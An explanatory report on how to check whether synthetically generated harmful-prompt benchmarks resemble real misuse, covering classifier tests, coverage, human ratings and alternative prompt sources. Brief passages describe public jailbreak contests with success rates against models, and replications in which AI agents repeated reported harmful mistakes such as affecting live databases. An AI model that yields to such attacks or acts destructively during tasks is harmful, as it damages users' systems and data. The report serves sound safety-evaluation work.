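A developer can check a set of generated harmful prompts before trusting the failure rates measured with it. Most checks compare the set with recorded user prompts, which should also be harmful. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) warns that collections such as AdvBench, in which every prompt is malicious, let classifiers succeed by trivial shortcuts. A classifier trained to distinguish AdvBench from everyday chat would mostly learn to recognise harm.

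### Training a classifier to separate the two sets

The developer mixes equal numbers of synthetic and real prompts, trains a classifier on part of the mixture and measures how often it labels the rest correctly. Variants of one seed prompt have to stay on the same side of that split. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising near-duplicates. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, and a higher accuracy *a* puts a lower limit on how different the sets are:

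total variation distance ≥ 2a − 1

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An accuracy of 80% therefore means a distance of at least 0.6, give or take sampling error. An accuracy near 50% is less conclusive, because a better classifier might still tell the distributions apart.

High accuracy does not by itself show that synthetic prompts are unrealistic, though, because classifiers can also tell collections of real conversations apart. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained classifiers to do this using only the users' messages. Accuracy was 62.8% for two releases of WildChat and 86.8% for two collections of chats that users had shared. For three other pairs, they matched the collections on task, topic, follow-up pattern, number of turns and length, and accuracy was still 74.9% to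 83.2%. If a classifier separated synthetic prompts from WildChat with 85% accuracy, the developer would need a real-versus-real baseline to interpret the score, such as the 78.7% accuracy with which Suh and Chang's classifier separated LMSYS-Chat-1M from WildChat.

The test is informative only if the real and synthetic prompts are formatted the same way. In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026), a classifier separated photographs from more heavily compressed copies of the same photographs almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.993), nearly as well as it separated synthetic images from real ones (0.999 or better). In text, privacy placeholders or stray line breaks from an export script could also let a classifier separate real prompts from synthetic ones.

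Length is a harder case because a difference in length may be a genuine fault of the synthetic set. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared real and synthetic queries to the same document search system. Real queries averaged 7 words and synthetic ones 10 to 20. Over 90% of the synthetic queries needed help from a language model, compared with only 27.8% of the real ones. It makes sense to run the classifier twice, with and without matching the lengths, to see whether synthetic prompts differ from real ones in anything besides length.

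The test doesn't need many real prompts. On a three-way task where guessing would score 33%, Suh and Chang's classifier reached 65.3% with 400 conversations from each collection and 72.5% with 40,000. The test can't show whether target models react to the differences it finds. For example, a classifier might recognize a generator's prompts because they all end with a full stop, even if this has no effect on refusals.

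### Measuring coverage in both directions

A classifier gives one number for all the differences between two sets. Coverage measures separate two faults, which are writing prompts that real users wouldn't send and leaving out prompts that they do send:

precision = share of synthetic prompts with a close real neighbour

recall = share of real prompts with a close synthetic neighbour

The developer converts all the prompts to embeddings and chooses a rule for "close". In a common rule described in *SOL* (2026), each text gets a radius equal to its distance from its fourth-nearest neighbour in the same set. A synthetic prompt counts as close if it falls within the radius of any real prompt. Recall is usually measured with the synthetic prompts' radii instead, which can overstate it when those prompts are sparse, since widely scattered prompts have large radii. A variant that uses only the real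 prompts' radii avoids this. The number of neighbours also affects the results. In *SOL*'s comparison of two text generators, one's lead on this variant fell from 1.91 percentage points with four neighbours to 0.25 with ten.

Suppose a developer compares 1,000 synthetic prompts with 1,000 real harmful ones. If 800 of the synthetic prompts have a close neighbour among the real ones, precision is 80%. If only 300 of the real prompts have a close neighbour among the synthetic ones, recall is 30%. The synthetic prompts are then mostly realistic but cover only a narrow range of the real ones. This could happen if the generator wrote convincing requests for phishing emails and fake reviews, but nothing about forged invoices or harassing a former partner.

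If the target model fails on 5% of the kinds of request the set covers, its failure rate on all the real prompts could be anywhere from 1.5% to 71.5%, because nobody has tested it on the other 70%. More phishing prompts won't narrow that range, so the developer should read the 700 uncovered real prompts and write new ones like them. The developer should also read the 200 synthetic prompts without a real neighbour. Some may be unnatural, but others may be plausible requests too rare to appear in a sample of 1,000, and a benchmark for severe harms should keep those.

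Real sets don't fully cover each other either. In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, one half of a set of real images covered 93% of the other half, a different real set covered 89%, and two synthetic sets covered 47% and 48%. When the embeddings were computed differently, both synthetic sets covered only 13%. A developer should therefore report the same figures for a second real collection and try more than one embedding.

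Coverage doesn't measure frequency, since one synthetic prompt can cover a hundred real ones. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) account for frequency in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They had 24 models play users with goals taken from real WildChat conversations about coding and writing. They had a model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster. On one measure, where 0 means no difference, two groups of real users with similar coding goals differed by 0.028, and the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. When they used the text of the conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because the shared subject matter hid the differences in behaviour. Coverage based on ordinary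 embeddings may likewise be a better test of whether a set is representative in content than in form.

### Asking people whether the prompts are plausible

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, offer a simple design for human ratings. They were building a safety filter and needed harmless counterparts to HarmBench's requests, so they had a model write 320. Three of them then independently rated 100 of these on three questions:

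- Would fully complying with the request cause real harm? (1 to 5)
- Does the request look harmful on its surface? (1 to 5)
- Would a user plausibly send it? (yes or no)

No request was rated harmful by a majority of raters, and the average rating for surface appearance was 1.23. Raters always judged the requests plausible. They agreed moderately about harm (kappa = 0.56).

The design should work well for harmful prompts too. The question about real harm would identify prompts that involve no clear violation, like many of those Chouldechova and colleagues examined, and the question about appearance would measure reliance on cue words. But the 100% plausibility score is weak evidence even about harmless prompts. The raters were among the paper's authors and, judging by the procedure described, rated only synthetic prompts, so there is no score for real prompts to compare it with.

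In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), three people were given 120 sets of three political prompts and ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to type them. They weren't told where each prompt came from. Each set held one real prompt from a chat log, one made from a template and one that Claude Opus 4.8 had written after seeing 20 real examples.

| Prompt | Average rank from people | Average rank from models |
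|---|---|---|
| From a chat log | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| Written by a model | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Made from a template | 1.53 | 2.26 |

(Lower is better. The raters could declare ties, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.)

People found the model-written prompts about as realistic as the logged ones. This is encouraging, but agreement among the three raters was low and none of the prompts asked for harmful help. The synthetic prompts were also clearer than the logged ones, with people scoring 0.82 at identifying the task in a synthetic prompt and 0.49 in a logged one. Individual prompts can therefore seem realistic even if the set as a whole is clearer than real traffic.

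Model raters are cheaper, but their results conflict. Chalkidis's model raters preferred synthetic prompts to real ones overall. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model judge scored real messages 4.07 for resemblance to a user's writing and GPT-5's reconstructions of the same messages 2.94. Those were the last messages of longer conversations, which may be harder to imitate than opening requests.

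Small rating studies can't establish that people are unable to tell synthetic text from real text. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested a judge on 60 course reviews, half of them real. The judge was right 43% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from 32% to 56%, too wide to show that its true accuracy was within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. If the judge was guessing, about 260 items would give an 80% chance of showing that its accuracy was within that range.

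Ratings also miss repetition, because each of a hundred near-identical prompts may be plausible on its own. Few raters have seen what people who misuse models write, so they may be judging prompts against a stereotype.

### Regenerating the set with another generator

A developer can check synthetic prompts without real ones by giving the same instructions and seed prompts to a second generator, applying the same filters, and testing the same target models on both versions of the benchmark.

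There is little evidence on harmful prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) regenerated 100 harmful requests, and the target model's safety scores changed by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The study used only one target model, so it couldn't test whether model rankings would change. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) regenerated 51 scenarios and describes the result as a robustness check that is too small to isolate the generator's effect.

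Xu and colleagues found that models favour themselves on their own translation tests, but they conclude that a benchmark written by a leading model is still reliable for comparing open models of very different quality. Checking a synthetic benchmark matters most when the models are close in quality.

A ranking can also change for reasons unrelated to the generator. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau:

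τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average was 0.89, so changing the wording reversed slightly less than one of the 15 pairs on average. A developer should keep the judge fixed and also regenerate the set with the original generator. A change in results is evidence of the second generator's effect only if it is larger than the change from that rerun.

If models rank the same when a different generator writes the prompts, that is evidence against generator self-bias but much weaker evidence that the prompts are realistic. Generators often produce the same few scenarios, so the rankings may agree even if both prompt sets miss most real misuse.

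### Other sources of prompts

Several methods give a benchmark something that a generator working from a list of harms lacks.

| Starting point | Who chooses the subject | Who writes the prompt | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | The developer and a model | A model | Profiles, or public threads to build them from |
| Forum posts | People on the forum | Usually a model | Posts on the relevant subject |
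| Incident reports | People involved in real events | Usually a model | Detailed reports, checked against their sources |
| Public contests | The organiser | Contestants | Prize money and many contestants |
| Expert knowledge | Experts | Experts | Specialists' time and secure storage |

**Personas.** *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used personas to generate abusive comments for testing moderation software. GPT-4o invented users with a biography, interests and habits. The researchers paired each user with a strategy, such as provoking people with a sensitive topic, and had a model reply to a real Reddit thread in that role. Two judge models rated 96.8% of the comments harmful, compared with 90.4% without personas. Most of the gain came from generators that had often failed to write harmful comments without a persona. The comments were also more varied. Llama's vocabulary,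 for example, grew from 4,044 words to 6,776.

Four detectors caught only 13.5% of the persona-based trolling comments on average, against 24.2% and 28.7% in two human-curated sets. This makes the synthetic comments useful for a stress test but doesn't show that they are realistic. They may be subtler than real ones, or the detectors may have seen the public sets in training. *NodeSyn* (2026) reports that its structured synthetic queries about self-harm drew more flagged answers than human-written ones, which also shows only that they were harder. In the trolling study, Lee and colleagues fixed the strategies in advance, so their method won't discover new ones. They also didn't test requests to chatbots.

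**Forum posts.** People on forums raise subjects that a language model might not generate. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, used models to pick out and sort requests for advice, and had GPT-4o turn them into general questions. Two researchers chose six questions for each of eight themes. The questions deliberately left out the poster's circumstances. A judge model rated the answers about 5 out of 7 for safety when it knew nothing about the user, but it rated them about 3 when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Adding up to five personal details to the question raised the vulnerable user's score to almost 4.

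These people were seeking advice rather than attempting misuse. Chu and colleagues' rewordings of 4chan posts are closer to misuse, although those posts weren't requests to a chatbot. Forums can also help developers improve their lists of harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found that social media posts about AI and privacy fell into four groups, including leaked personal data and leaked company code. Lists written by experts often combine these groups into one category.

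**Incident reports** show that a harm happened but rarely give the wording of the request. In *Child Safety in Generative AI*, Kong (2026) gave a small model the titles and descriptions of 13 education incidents and asked it for five harmful prompts the user had probably typed in each case. More than half of the 65 prompts were about cheating, and some were as blunt as any in AdvBench. Because each incident produced five prompts, the effective sample size could be as low as 13.

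In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) took more care with accidents involving AI agents. They checked 253 reports against more detailed sources and corrected 76. Two contradicted their sources. In one, the headline blamed an agent for deleting a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error. They then built 108 offline replications, each with a matched control that lacked only the supposed cause. For example, an agent's tests shared a database with a live website in one replication and used a temporary database in its control. Five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

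Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, so this is mostly not a test of misuse. But matched controls would suit misuse benchmarks well, because if a model refuses a request both with and without its harmful element, the refusal is probably a reaction to something else, such as a cue word. Incident reports can't show how often incidents happen, however. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's warning to this effect about the reports in its long-running voluntary aviation reporting system.

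**Public contests** let people write their own attacks and adapt them after a refusal. Gray Swan has run 19 contests since September 2024 and paid over $1 million in prizes. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models without knowing the models' names. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, and 1,179 people, roughly a quarter, succeeded at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

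Contest prompts are still artificial, because the contestants only want a prize. They sent over 1,200 messages each on average, far more than most real users would send. Contests are therefore good for finding attacks that work, but their success rates don't estimate how often ordinary misusers succeed.

**Expert-written prompts.** FORTRESS used prompts written by experts, an approach that suits the rarest and most severe harms. Experts can tell whether an answer would remove a real obstacle for an attacker, which the model that generates prompts or an ordinary rater may get wrong. But experts are expensive and may imagine attackers who know as much as they do. Their prompts can also contain hazardous detail, which is a reason to keep the prompts private.

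### What real prompts cost

Real prompts remain the best reference for most of these checks, but they are hard to collect and share. People who misuse a chatbot are unlikely to donate their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected donated histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using software that removed names on the donor's own device. The text won't be published, but academics can apply for part of it under an agreement that forbids identifying anyone.

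Unusual wording or a combination of details can identify a person even after names are removed, so *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) recommends controlling access and keeping as little data as possible. The dataset *sharetrawl* contains conversations that people had published online, some of them harmful. Its owners follow part of that advice by approving each research user by hand. Published chats leave out whatever people prefer to hide, which presumably includes most serious misuse.

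Another option is to release a synthetic copy of a private log. The method in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) protects people's privacy by avoiding output that resembles unusual texts. On one set of instructions, the copy covered 97% of the common texts but only 41% of all texts. Such a method therefore leaves out rare harmful requests.

CDT (2024), a US digital-rights group, suggested that researchers might study logs in "clean rooms", where they can analyse data without taking it away. Anthropic tried something similar in its Anthropic Insights pilot, where outside researchers chose the questions and received descriptions of groups of conversations with a count for each, but never the conversations themselves. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the partners were teams at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation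 group METR, and each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A system like this could show how often common kinds of misuse occur. It can't show how misusers word their requests, and it may miss rare harms because it drops small groups of conversations.

Companies could also share descriptions of attacks, which are easier to share than conversations, and developers could build prompts from them. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. European law might eventually force wider access to data. If the EU classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, vetted researchers could request data on individual users' interactions (Kempermann et al., 2025).

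Once prompts are public, they can leak into training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one safety filter was right on 85.3% of a full test set but only 33.8% of new prompts that didn't come from public datasets, though the new prompts may also have been harder. Leakage affects both synthetic and real prompts, but a developer can easily replace synthetic ones. Real prompts also become outdated. Chalkidis found only four prompts about the US-Israeli conflict with Iran in the public logs, because most of the logs predate it.

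### A procedure for benchmark authors

A developer with a modest budget could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which misusers the benchmark should represent, and whether it should match them in content, form or frequency, or predict failure rates.
2. Obtain a few hundred real harmful requests. Use some as examples for the generator and set the rest aside for checking.
3. Generate prompts with at least two models. Add prompts from incidents, contests or experts for harms that the real sample lacks.
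4. Remove near-duplicates, then have outsiders rate a sample mixed with real prompts without knowing which is which.
5. Run the classifier and measure coverage in both directions against the requests set aside, with a second real collection as the baseline. Fill the gaps, and check the revised set on fresh real prompts.
6. Test several models on each generator's version with the same judge, and see whether their order changes.
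7. Weight the results by real frequency if it is known, and otherwise report each category separately. A company with its own traffic can add a deployment simulation.
8. Keep some prompts private and set a date for replacing the set.

The release should state:

- how many prompts people wrote, how many models wrote, and how many are a mixture
- the source of each prompt, such as a seed prompt, an older dataset, a forum post or an incident
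- the name and version of each generator, and its full instructions
- which products and dates any real prompts came from, and what their authors agreed to
- what each filter removed, especially filters that depend on whether models refused
- the number of independent seed prompts as well as the total number of prompts
- whether any generator also served as the judge or as a target model
- the results of the checks, with their real-versus-real baselines
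- the harms, languages and kinds of misuse that the benchmark leaves out
- which prompts are public, and since when
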